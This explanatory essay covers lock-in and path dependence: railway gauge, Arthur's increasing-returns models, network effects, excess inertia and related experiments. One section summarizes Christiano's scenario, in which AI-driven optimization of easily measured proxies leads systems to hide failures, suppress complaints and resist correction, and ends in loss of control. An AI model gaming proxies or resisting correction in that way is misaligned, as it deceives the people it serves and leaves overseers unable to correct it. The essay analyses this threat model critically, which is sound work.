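# Increasing returns, path dependence and lock-in: how standards, institutions and measured targets become hard to change

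## What lock-in means, and why it matters for systems that optimize measured targets

Lock-in occurs when a technology, rule or measure stays in use because switching alone would cost each party more than that party would gain, or because switching would cost more than anyone will pay. The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur developed the idea in the 1980s, mainly to explain why some technical standards outlive the reasons for choosing them. The width of railway track is one example.

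More than half of the world's railway routes, including some where trains run at 300 kilometres an hour, have rails 4 feet 8½ inches (1,435 millimetres) apart. That distance, the gauge, comes from a primitive horse-drawn coal tramway that served a few mines near Newcastle. The British engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience there, and he kept the same gauge when he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. According to the economic historian Douglas Puffert's survey of path dependence for EH.net, Stephenson never worked out the best gauge for a steam railway. Many early builders in Britain, continental Europe and North America then took his line as their model. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, and many would choose one today if the choice were open, but they do not think the gain would repay the cost of conversion.

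### The terms

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as present conditions. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed rails 5 feet 6 inches apart, and if they had won, a different width might now be standard. One common cause of path dependence is increasing returns to adoption, where each new adopter of an option makes it more attractive to the next. A new railway saves money and offers better service if its trains can run directly onto its neighbours' track, so every line built to Stephenson's gauge gave the next builder a reason to use the same gauge.

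Three kinds of cost make an established choice hard to leave. A switching cost is what someone must spend or give up to move from one option to another. Spain's railway gauge differs from that of France, and Puffert reports an estimate of 5 billion dollars for converting it, which Spain has not done. A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered. A railway that owns an obsolete locomotive will sensibly keep it as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one, because replacing the old engine would not recover its purchase price. A complementary investment is spending on equipment, skills, software or contracts that are useful only while the thing they fit remains in use, as a wagon is useful only while there is track to fit its wheels. None of the track or rolling stock of Stephenson's day is still in use, but the gauge has survived because each replacement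 had to fit the equipment that had not yet worn out.

A measured target is a number used in place of a goal that is harder to measure, and a system or an organization is rewarded for raising it. Exam results become a measured target when a ministry bases school funding on them. Scores go up when pupils learn more, but also when teachers drill them on last year's questions.

Under these definitions, lock-in is not necessarily a mistake. If the engineers are right about the cost of conversion, keeping the gauge is sensible. Economists call a bad outcome a remediable inefficiency when correcting it would gain more than it would cost, and some doubt that such cases last long.

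### Two senses of the word

Writers on the very long-run future use "lock-in" in a different sense. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, asked whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human) would make it feasible to build institutions that last for millions of years. In their definition, a feature of the future locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that time, and far fewer outcomes are still at all likely afterwards. Human extinction would count, as would a wave of space settlement in many directions that made it permanently infeasible for the settlers to coordinate.

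They considered but set aside an older definition from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which says that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilization's future become almost impossible to change. They think this definition requires saying for whom change is impossible, which is hard to settle when some of the parties are beings built to dislike the change.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls their definition of lock-in the best he knows, but he finds the term awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can escape. One of the central cases he has in mind is a society whose rulers could change it at any time but never do. He also points out that this definition draws no sharp boundary between lock-in and a large amount of predictable path dependence, and he uses "persistent path-dependence" as his main concept instead.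 His example is a world in which either the United States or China becomes dominant after the arrival of superintelligent AI. The form of government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but which country had become dominant could still matter enormously.

Something can be locked in under one definition and not the other. Spain's rail gauge is locked in by the economists' definition, though nobody expects it to shape the world a million years from now. If a ruler could rewrite the constitution tomorrow at no cost but certainly never will, the constitution is locked in only by the other definition. From here on, "lock-in" has the economists' meaning, because a company or ministry that finds it has given an AI system the wrong target needs to correct it within months or years. On that timescale, it matters who would have to pay for the correction and who would have to change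 together.

### Christiano's claim

Whether such a target could still be changed is a recurring question in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), a March 2019 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety. Paul Christiano described what he thought would happen if people built powerful AI without solving intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. The first half of the post is about measured targets and doesn't assume that AI systems come to seek influence for themselves, which is the subject of the second half.

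Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whichever works, but this method fails for helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was any good. Similarly, lowering reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than helping people live well. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it speeds up work on easily measured goals far more than on the others, and it adds to existing pressures within institutions to favour whatever is easy to measure.

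People will build proxies for what they care about, such as profit for value to consumers, or the public's reported sense of security for safety. Under enough optimization, these proxies stop tracking the goal. A law enforcement system that scores well on reported security can end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano expects that for a while people will recognize such problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions case by case. Then the fixes will become too complex for human reasoning and require trial and error, which again optimizes for something easy to measure. Eventually, large attempts at correction will meet resistance from what he calls "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

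This argument contains two claims. The first is that people lose the ability to tell that a target is bad, or to write a better one. The second is that they try to correct the target and cannot. Only the second is about lock-in, and the post only briefly explains how it would work. It could happen in at least two ways. In one, corporations that optimize for profit capture the regulators who would restrain them. In the other, a state that does impose restraints falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. This second case fits the definition of lock-in exactly, because each state loses by acting alone even if all would gain by acting together.

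Christiano thought this failure was possible but did not predict it. In his replies under the post, he said his median outcome was that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, though he allowed that the time in which they could still have acted might look short to an onlooker. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, doubted in the same thread that a halfway state would last. He thought that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would immediately use them to build better ones and would largely undo things like Facebook's click-maximizing. If people had already lost the power to undo such things, he thought the situation would progress to a near-total loss of control.

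### The historical objection

The LessWrong user Grue_Slinky replied in a separate post, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, with three objections, none of which he or she claimed was decisive. One was that by the end of the 2010s there was no particular sign of the process Christiano described, although machine learning was already in wide use. Another was that it was unclear why ease of measurement should matter more than the other things machine learning depends on, such as large data sets. The third was a historical argument, illustrated with the example of a diet, that whenever people invent a new method of solving problems, they try it on everything, soon notice where it fails to give them what they wanted, and stop using it there, rarely doing large-scale harm on the way.

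In 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex method for solving linear programs. A linear program is a problem of choosing quantities x₁, x₂, … to minimize or maximize a sum such as c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … within linear limits. In the classic diet problem, each x is an amount of some food, each c is its price, and the limits require the diet to supply enough of every nutrient. Dantzig (1990) recalled in *The Diet Problem* that the first large test of his method used data on 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements, which the economist George Stigler had published in 1945. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 man-days to find the cheapest adequate diet, which cost $39.69 a year. Stigler had come within 24 cents of that cost without the method.

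Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes Stigler's warning that nobody was supposed to eat this diet. It also quotes his explanation that professional dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods, which Stigler had deliberately left out.

In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. The aim was to maximize the feeling of fullness while keeping each day's intake below 1,500 calories. Dantzig measured fullness as the weight of each food minus the weight of its water, and he entered figures for more than 500 foods into an IBM 701. The first menu looked odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar's water content as zero, and because the objective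 was linear, the last gallon counted for as much as the first. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes. The next menu had two pounds of bran a day, and after he limited the bran, the one after that had two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which had much the same nutrients. His wife Anne, who had been reading the menus, then took some ideas from them and put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

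The critic thinks this is how such things normally go. Since 1950, people have mostly used computers for the problems they wanted to solve, although someone anticipating the spread of algorithms back then might have feared for love, honour and justice.

Commenters on the critique doubted that the precedent carries over. One thought that Christiano's scenario applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90 percent, a situation with hardly any historical precedent. Another pointed out that the early algorithms gave recommendations, which people could ignore, so trying them out carried almost no risk, whereas a system that acts with some autonomy can do unexpected things before anyone notices. The same commenter cited social media's recommendation software as a case already under way, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell's charge that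 a system rewarded for clicks changes its users so that they become easier to predict. In the quoted passage, Yann LeCun of Facebook replies that the company had changed this a while before. The example does not settle much, because the harm may have been real but at least partly corrected.

The diet example supports the critic less than it seems to. Dantzig added the kind of case-by-case limits that Christiano expects people to impose, but they did not fix the target. When he limited bran, molasses replaced it. The trouble ended when Anne stopped treating the computer's output as an instruction. She could do that easily because the same man chose the target, read the results and had to drink the bouillon. No one else's work depended on the menu, and no one earned anything from the vinegar. The mistakes were also obviously absurd, and Conversable Economist warns that other wrong answers from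 a computer can be just as deeply flawed but less vivid.

The railway gauge had almost none of these advantages. By the late 1830s, within ten years of the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line, locomotive builders were finding that Stephenson's width made it harder to build more powerful engines. Changes in engine design soon removed much of the problem, but the width stayed, and engineers who would prefer another still build to it. Being able to notice a problem doesn't mean being able to correct it, and the diet rigorously tests only the ability to notice.

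To judge between Christiano and his critic, we need to know what would keep a measured target in place after people had seen that it was wrong. Some possible causes are the same costs that keep a railway gauge in place, others are political, and Sam Clarke has since proposed five mechanisms specific to Christiano's scenario. We also need to know what ended earlier cases of lock-in, since some did end. Britain's Great Western Railway, for example, used its own gauge for more than half a century before giving it up in 1892.

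## How increasing returns turn a small early lead into lock-in

Switching costs and complementary investments explain why a railway keeps its gauge, but not how one gauge spread so widely or whether merit had much to do with it. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall considered an industry in which each firm's costs fall as it grows. He concluded that one firm would end up with the whole market, but he could not say which, because that depended on which firm got a good start.

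W. Brian Arthur modelled how a small early lead can decide which option wins. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no bias towards either side of the road. At first they drive on both sides. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it, and after that no small inducement would persuade any driver to switch. The winning side need not be the better one, and an event as minor as a dog running into the road may have helped decide which side won. Arthur reports in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before it appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

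### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

Suppose people are replacing an outmoded technology, such as the horse and buggy, with one of two new ones, A and B. Each person uses the old equipment until it wears out, must then choose a replacement immediately, and keeps that replacement for good. Half of them, whom Arthur calls type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. When choosing, everyone knows exactly what return they will get from each technology.

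The payoffs rise with the number of earlier adopters. In the numerical version that Puffert adapts from the 1989 article, the preferred technology pays 10 plus 0.1 for each person who has already adopted it, and the other pays 8 plus 0.1 for each of its own earlier adopters. If *a* people have chosen A so far and *b* have chosen B, the payoffs are:

| | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
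| S adopter | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

The first few people follow their own tastes. An S adopter chooses A over B when 8 + 0.1*a* is greater than 10 + 0.1*b*, which happens when A is more than 20 adopters ahead. For example, with 80 adopters of A and 59 of B, an S adopter would get 16 from A and 15.9 from B. From then on both types choose A, and each choice adds to its lead, so no later S adopter has a reason to choose B. The same thing happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead.

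Only the order of arrival decides which of these happens. Arthur imagines an observer who knows everything about the market, including everyone's payoffs, except when each person's old equipment will wear out. To this observer, the next person is equally likely to be an R or an S. Arthur defines "historical small events" as those too detailed for the observer to know about, so he doesn't have to claim that anything is truly random.

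### The lead as a random walk

As long as neither technology is more than 20 adopters ahead, each R adopter raises A's lead by one and each S adopter lowers it by one. The lead therefore follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings in a fair coin-toss game. The two points of no return are called absorbing barriers. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix on a journal's website, treats the model as a case of gambler's ruin, the problem in which two players toss a coin until one of them has lost everything.

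A fair walk that starts from zero takes *k*² steps on average to get *k* away in either direction, so lock-in takes about 20² = 400 adoptions on average. (The exact figure is between 400 and 441, depending on what people do when the lead is 20 and the payoffs tie.) The distance to the barrier is the strength of people's tastes divided by the benefit from each extra adopter, here 2 ÷ 0.1. If each adopter added 0.2 instead, the barrier would be 10 away and lock-in would take about 100 adoptions. If each added 0.01, it would take about 40,000, so a market with weak increasing returns may take a very long time to lock in.

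A and B have equal chances of winning if they start even. A lead of one adopter raises A's chance to about 52 percent, and a lead of ten raises it to about 75 percent, so an early lead matters less than popular accounts suggest. No single early choice settles the outcome, but chance gains can add up and eventually settle it.

Without increasing returns, a small early lead does not turn into lock-in. If earlier adopters made no difference to the payoffs, every R would choose A and every S would choose B. The lead would still fluctuate, but it would grow much more slowly than the total. After 10,000 adoptions a typical lead is about 100, so A's share is about half a percentage point away from 50%. If payoffs fell as adoption rose, the lead would stay small, because people would abandon a technology that got too far ahead. Arthur's example is hydropower in Norway, where further dams cost more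 as the good sites run out.

| As adoption rises, payoffs … | A's lead … | A's eventual share | A small subsidy … |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay constant | wanders, but more slowly than the total grows | one half | changes nothing |
| fall | turns back at about 20 | one half | changes some later choices |
| rise | passes 20 and keeps growing | all or nothing | changes nothing after lock-in |

Arthur draws four conclusions about the last case. The outcome can be inefficient even though every individual chose rationally. It is inflexible because the gap between the two payoffs widens with each adoption, so a small tax or subsidy soon has no effect. It is unpredictable because an observer can be sure that one technology will take the market but cannot tell which. Early events also do not average out, which Arthur calls non-ergodicity.

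Arthur argues that the superiority of petrol cars over steam cars today may be a result of petrol's victory rather than the reason for it, because a technology improves as people use it. He thinks petrol gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day and larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to them. He cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional engine and cost no more to fuel, although he advises caution about such engineering claims.

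The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object to a similar argument about electric cars. They argue that it can be neither proved nor refuted, because nobody can know what decades of research would have done for a technology that nobody developed. That seems right, but it means that the quality of today's petrol engine is poor evidence that petrol was the better choice in 1898.

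### Why each adopter helps the next

In later work Arthur gave four sources of increasing returns. The simplest is a large set-up cost, which falls per user as the number of users grows. A railway must pay for its track however much freight it carries, and studies of American railroads since 1870 have found that costs fall as traffic becomes denser. Arthur suggests that if road and rail start with similar costs, well-timed lobbying could bring one of them enough extra traffic to lower its costs and attract still more.

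Learning is another source of increasing returns. Engineers improve a design by watching it in use, and supersonic aircraft improved quickly once they had spent time in the air. The third source is coordination, also called a network effect, in which people gain from doing what others do. In the fifteenth century some clocks, including the 1433 clock in Florence cathedral, had hands that turned anticlockwise. This convention died out after about 1550, although clockwise hands probably don't tell the time any better.

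The last source is expectations. When people want to choose whatever will prevail, a belief that A will win gives them a reason to choose A, and the belief can come true even if there was very little evidence for it at first. According to the abstract of the 1989 article, rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in more likely.

Some sources of increasing returns last longer than others. Engineers may run out of things to learn about a design, while a telephone network keeps getting more useful as people join it.

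### When the market stays shared

Arthur thought that increasing returns can leave more than one winner. Ring frames and mules, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, shared the market until the 1920s. Rings were more efficient but needed a narrow range of cotton grades, and manufacturers had access to different kinds of cotton.

A market can also stay shared because returns stop increasing. Suppose the bonus in the first table stops growing at 15 adopters. Then the most anyone can gain by choosing the more popular technology is 1.5, which is less than the 2 they would lose by giving up the one they prefer. Nobody ever switches, and the market splits evenly.

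Now suppose the bonus stops growing at 100 adopters. A lead of more than 20 can still lock the market in early on. But once both technologies have more than 80 adopters, their bonuses always differ by less than 2, so neither can drive the other out. Since a lead takes about 400 adoptions on average to grow past 20, most markets of this kind would reach that point first and stay shared.

Arthur had worked out a more general rule with the probability theorists Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski in a paper published in Russian in 1983. The rule extends the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one white. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls approaches a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the generalized version, the chance that the next ball is red can be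 any function *q*(*x*) of the current red share *x*. In his foreword to *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* (1994), Kenneth Arrow identified these processes as a distinctive feature of Arthur's work.

Roughly, the theorem is that the red share almost surely settles at a stable point where *q*(*x*) = *x*. If the share drifts a little above that point, the chance of adding another red ball is lower than the share, so the share comes back down. If it drifts below, the opposite happens.

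For the two technologies, let *x* be A's share of adopters. With unlimited increasing returns, a share of 51 percent after 10,000 adoptions means a lead of 200. Everyone then chooses A, so *q* = 1 and the share rises towards 1. Any share below one half falls towards 0 in the same way. An even split satisfies *q*(*x*) = *x*, but the slightest drift ends it. If returns are limited and have run out for both technologies, people follow their own tastes again, so *q* is one half whatever the current share is, and the even split becomes stable. A or B may still take the whole market if the bonus can grow large enough to keep a newcomer from getting started.

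### An inferior option that everyone picks

In the first table, neither technology is better for everybody, so half the adopters are disappointed whichever one wins. Arthur used a second table, in which all adopters have the same tastes, to show that everyone can end up with the worse option. Technology A is worth 10 to an adopter, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter.

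The first person compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, the third compares 10.2 with 4, and nobody ever chooses B. Yet a hundred people would get 1,885 in total if they all chose B, compared with 1,495 if they all chose A. B gives the higher total when there are more than 61 adopters, but the early ones would have to accept less so that later ones could get more, and they have no reason to do that.

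The adopters in this case are all alike, so A wins whatever order they arrive in. The table therefore shows lock-in without path dependence, as Liebowitz and Margolis note. The two are easy to confuse, partly because people now apply the term "path dependence" to almost any process in which they can find increasing returns, as Scott Page observed in *Path Dependence* (2006).

Suppose a government learns of B's advantage after *n* people have chosen A. Arthur points out that a small subsidy will not help, because a subsidy has to close the whole gap between A's current payoff and B's starting payoff. He does not work out the total cost, but the following calculation does, using only the numbers in his table.

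The next person would get 10 + 0.1*n* from A and 4 from B, so the government has to pay the difference, 6 + 0.1*n*, to get B its first adopter. An offer of any less changes nothing. Each person who takes B makes it worth 0.3 more to the next, so each subsidy can be 0.3 smaller than the one before. After (6 + 0.1*n*) ÷ 0.3 people, B is attractive enough without help. On a graph, the payments form a triangle with the first payment as its height and the number of people paid as its base. The total is therefore about

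½ × (6 + 0.1*n*) × (6 + 0.1*n*) ÷ 0.3 = (6 + 0.1*n*)² ÷ 0.6.

| People who have already chosen A | First payment | People paid | Total subsidy | Further adopters needed to make the move worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 9 | 30 | 135 | 90 |
| 90 | 15 | 50 | 375 | 150 |

Adding up the payments one by one gives slightly higher totals of 63, 139.5 and 382.5. The cost rises with the square of the gap, so each further adopter of A adds more to it than the one before. The first adopter adds about 2, the 31st about 3 and the 91st about 5.

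The last column shows when switching to B is worthwhile overall. A subsidy only moves money from one person to another, so this depends on what adopters get from the technologies themselves. The first people to take B get less than they would have from A, and later ones get more. Together they gain only if at least about 60 + *n* people are still to come. In a market that will have 300 adopters, the switch is worth making until about 120 have chosen A. After that, the inefficiency is no longer remediable, even though everyone may agree that B would have been the better choice at the start.

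An exam that becomes more useful to each school as more schools adopt it could follow the same pattern. A ministry might easily replace the exam if it found a fault in the first year, but might rightly decide to keep the exam if it found the same fault ten years later.

Arthur advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt adoption towards it at the outset. Later, small subsidies have no effect, and a subsidy large enough to work may drive the other technology out entirely, which is a problem for a government that wants to keep both road and rail. But intervening early means choosing before anyone has much evidence. The only sure way to learn that B gains 0.3 from each adopter is for people to adopt it, and Arthur acknowledges that exploring large numbers of unknown technologies also has obvious costs.

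### What the result depends on

The second table depends heavily on Arthur's simplifying assumptions. Adopters cannot wait, and they consider only the benefit each technology gives them now. Nobody owns B or has any reason to promote it. People who have chosen A never leave it, so B can grow only by attracting new adopters.

Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the first three. They argue that if people know the table, nobody will want to adopt first, since everyone does better by adopting later. Arthur rules this out by assuming that the old equipment has worn out and its owner cannot do without a replacement. That assumption is reasonable for a carter whose wagon has collapsed, but less so for a firm that could put off buying new software for a year.

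They also consider a different reading of the table, in which everyone's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, as it does with many standards. B is better for everyone if there will be more than 30 adopters, and people who all know this could all choose B. But they could also all choose A, because someone who expects the rest to choose A does best by joining them. Knowing the payoffs doesn't solve this coordination problem.

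Liebowitz and Margolis's most important objection is that someone who owned B could sell it below cost to the first customers and charge more later. They compare this to a landowner who offers cheap leases to the first firms in a new district, knowing that rents will rise when others want to be near them. If A had an owner too, both would offer discounts, but B's owner could afford larger ones because B will eventually create more wealth. They calculate that, with a hundred firms expected, the owner of site A could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract them, and the owner of site B up to 2,090. By their own method the second figure should be 1,750, which is still more than A's owner could spend.

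In Arthur's example, this strategy looks easy if the owner starts early. If nobody has chosen A yet, B's owner has to give the first 20 customers discounts worth 63 in total. The owner can then charge each later customer the full amount by which B is better than A, and recovers the money by the 41st customer. If 90 people have already chosen A, the discounts total 382.5 and the owner doesn't break even until the 101st customer. These figures leave out interest and assume that A has no owner who cuts prices in response. So ownership can prevent the bad outcome, but the longer the owner waits, the more it has to spend on discounts.

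Puffert thinks the reply is weakest where it requires an owner to know that B will turn out better. Foresight is usually poor when a product is new and untested, and both suppliers and customers may wrongly expect A to stay ahead. Paul David had already argued in 1987 that a market can lock in before anyone knows what the alternatives would be worth. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this can happen, but they do not count it as a market failure, since nobody at the time could have known better. That is a fair point about whom to blame, but switching is still costly once people do know.

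Paying early adopters also makes sense only if the payer owns the technology and can charge later adopters. Arthur deliberately confined his model to techniques open to all, and he doubted that patents could provide such ownership. Latecomers could easily get around a patent on one design of steam engine, while a patent on steam propulsion in general would stop everyone else from exploring it. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract may have had the better gauge, but they could not have collected a fee from every later railway that adopted it, so they had little reason to pay the first few railways to use it.

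## Network effects and the difficulty of moving together

In Arthur's model, people who have chosen a technology never leave it. In practice, users can often switch. A firm can convert its files to another format, and a school can enter its pupils for another exam. Yet users may all stay with an option they all think is worse, because what each of them gets from an option depends on how many others use it.

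### Direct and indirect network effects

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several ways in which extra users make a product more valuable. A network effect is direct when users benefit from connecting with each other, as with a telephone, which is more useful when more households have one. It is indirect when extra users attract something else that people want. Software companies write more programs for a popular type of computer, so a buyer benefits when more people own one, even if they never exchange files. Repair services can have a similar effect. Foreign car makers at first sold fewer cars because buyers knew that their service networks were small and inexperienced.

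Compatibility determines which other people's choices matter to a buyer. All stereos could play the same records, so the number of people who owned a particular brand didn't matter to a buyer. VHS and Betamax video recorders needed different tapes, so each format had its own network of users.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer is willing to pay *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is what the product is worth to that buyer by itself and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network with *y* users. Buyers have to choose before they know *y*, so they rely on their expectations. Katz and Shapiro considered only outcomes in which these expectations prove correct. If all the firms' products are compatible, there is only one such outcome, in which the firms share the market equally. If the products are incompatible, there may be several, including some in which a single firm makes all the sales. Whichever firm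 buyers expect to dominate can then do so, because they will pay more for its product.

The model also predicts that firms with large networks or good reputations will tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit buyers and firms taken together. Firms with small networks will tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. In a survey of this research, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, especially dominant firms that already have many users.

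### How many others must move

Suppose many organizations use an old standard when a better one appears. The old standard is worth 10 to each user, plus 10 times the share of users who use it. The new one is worth 12, plus 10 times its own share.

| Share who have moved | Old standard is worth | New standard is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 12 |
| 20% | 18 | 14 |
| 40% | 16 | 16 |
| 60% | 14 | 18 |
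| 100% | 10 | 22 |

If everyone moved, each organization would get 22 instead of 20. But an organization that moves alone gets only 12, and nobody gains by moving until 40 percent of the others have. At that point both standards are worth 16, down from 20 at the start. A gradual change would therefore make everyone worse off for a while, including those who stayed with the old standard.

To put this generally, let *d* be the new standard's own advantage, *n* the value of having everyone on the same standard, and *x* the share who have moved. The new standard is the better choice when *d* + *nx* is greater than *n*(1 − *x*), which means that

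*x* > ½ − *d* ÷ 2*n*.

With *d* = 2 and *n* = 10, the threshold is 40 percent. It falls as the new standard's own advantage grows:

| Own advantage of the new standard | Share who must move first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 10 | 0% |

A switching cost reduces the new standard's advantage. If moving costs each user 1, the threshold rises to 45 percent, though everyone would still be 1 better off if all moved. If it costs 3, everyone would be worse off if all moved, so staying is sensible. Economists use the term excess inertia only when users stay with an old standard although all would be better off if all moved, as they would be when the cost is 1.

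A converter, which lets the two standards work together, lowers the threshold. If it gives each user half the usual benefit from people on the other standard, the threshold in the original example falls from 40 to 30 percent. If it gives 80 percent of the benefit, an organization that moves alone gets 12 + 8 = 20, the same as before, so it can move without waiting for anyone. This is one reason a dominant firm may not want its product to be compatible with a newcomer's.

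A measured target can have a threshold too. If universities compare applicants by their marks in one exam and only one school switches to a better exam, its pupils' marks will be hard to compare with those of other applicants.

### When everyone knows what the others want

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that a threshold need not stop people from moving. Suppose ten firms with the payoffs above decide one after another. Each can see what the earlier firms chose, and none can reverse its decision. Each firm's payoff depends on what all ten end up choosing.

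If the first nine firms have moved, the tenth gets 22 by moving and 11 by staying, so it will move. The ninth firm can predict this, so if eight have moved before it, it moves too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth firm, the seventh, and so on back to the first, which can safely move because the others will follow. When all the firms prefer the new standard and know that the others do too, there is no excess inertia.

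This argument relies on strong assumptions about the first firm. The firm must be sure that all nine others prefer the new standard and that each of them trusts the ones after it to switch. It must also be able to absorb the losses from using the new standard alone until the others join it.

### When they do not know

Farrell and Saloner also considered firms that know their own preferences but not each other's. Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, turned this version into a game for two players, which they then tested in a laboratory. Each player privately draws a number *t* between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, which shows how much that player likes a new platform. The payoffs are:

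| | The other stays | The other moves |
|---|---|---|
| You stay | 7 | 5 |
| You move | *t* | *t* + 2 |

Each player can move in the first of two stages, or wait and see what the other does before making a final choice. Players cannot reverse a move.

A player with a draw above 5 would like both to move, since *t* + 2 is then greater than 7. A player with a draw below 3 will not move even if the other does. In between, what matters is whether a player is willing to go first. Call the lowest draw at which this is worthwhile *T*, and consider what going first changes:

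- If the other player drew less than 3, the leader ends up alone and gets *t* instead of 7.
- If the other drew between 3 and *T*, that player follows, and the leader gets *t* + 2 instead of 7.
- If the other drew more than *T*, that player was going to move anyway, so it makes no difference.

For someone whose draw is exactly *T*, the expected loss in the first case equals the expected gain in the second. The chances of the two cases are 3/10 and (*T* − 3)/10, so

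3 × (7 − *T*) = (*T* − 3) × (*T* − 5),

which gives *T* = 6. If both players draw between 5 and 6, both would like to move, but both wait for the other and neither moves.

With these payoffs, excess inertia affects only 4 percent of the pairs in which both players prefer the new platform. Heggedal and colleagues also used a second version, in which a player who ends up alone on the new platform gets *t*/2 instead of *t*. This raises *T* to about 7.3, and about 21 percent of the pairs in which both players want to move stay where they are. The players would gain as much by moving together as in the first version, but going first is riskier.

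The same game can produce too much movement. In the first version, a player who draws 6.1 will go first, and a partner who draws 3.1 will follow, but only to avoid being left behind. They get 8.1 and 5.1, or 13.2 in total, when staying would have given them 7 each, or 14.

### What players did

Heggedal and colleagues ran ten sessions of these two versions, with 16 to 20 students in each, and an eleventh session in which players could send messages. The students played 1,913 games in all and never met the same partner twice.

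Players whose draws made them natural followers usually copied their partner. When the partner moved first, they followed in 90 percent of cases in the first version and 87 percent in the second. When the partner waited, they stayed put in 92 and 93 percent of cases, respectively.

Players were less willing to move first than the theory predicts. In the first version, players with a draw above 7 do better by moving even if their partner never follows, and 92 percent of them moved at once. In the second version, moving benefited players with equally high draws only if their partner followed, so only 71 percent of them moved at once.

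In the eleventh session, 20 students could each send a non-binding message saying which platform they would choose. Pairs who sent the same message earned 95 percent of the maximum possible, compared with 89 percent for similar pairs who could not communicate. A single session is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the theory, in which messages remove excess inertia between players who want the same thing. Messages help less when players disagree. After hearing that a partner prefers to stay, a player needs a draw of 6.2 rather than 6 to risk going first, because the partner is now less likely to follow.

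A leader may also have less influence when nobody knows how good the new option is. Heggedal and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman (2014), in which players were uncertain about the option's quality rather than about each other's tastes. In that experiment, the benefit of making the same choice as others did not strongly determine what players did.

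### Users who cannot move

Some users cannot join a move to a new standard because they have recently bought equipment for the old one. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examines how this installed base affects a gradual transition. Early adopters of the new standard bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else, which can produce excess inertia. If later users also adopt it, they leave the installed base stranded. Because they do not bear that loss themselves, they may switch when it would be better overall if they did not, which Farrell and Saloner call excess momentum.

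The payoffs from the threshold example show both the gain and the loss. Suppose there will eventually be 100 users, and some already have the old standard and cannot leave it. If all the others choose the new standard, they each get 12 plus 10 times their share of the 100 users. If they all choose the old one, everyone gets 20.

| Users who cannot move | Others gain or lose (each) | Stranded users lose (each) | Total change |
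|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1.5 | 9.5 | +95 |
| 15 | +0.5 | 8.5 | −85 |
| 25 | −0.5 | 7.5 | −225 |

With fewer than 10 stranded users, the switch is worth making overall. With between 10 and 20, the later users still gain by switching together, but the stranded users lose more than the others gain. With more than 20, even the later users would do better on the old standard.

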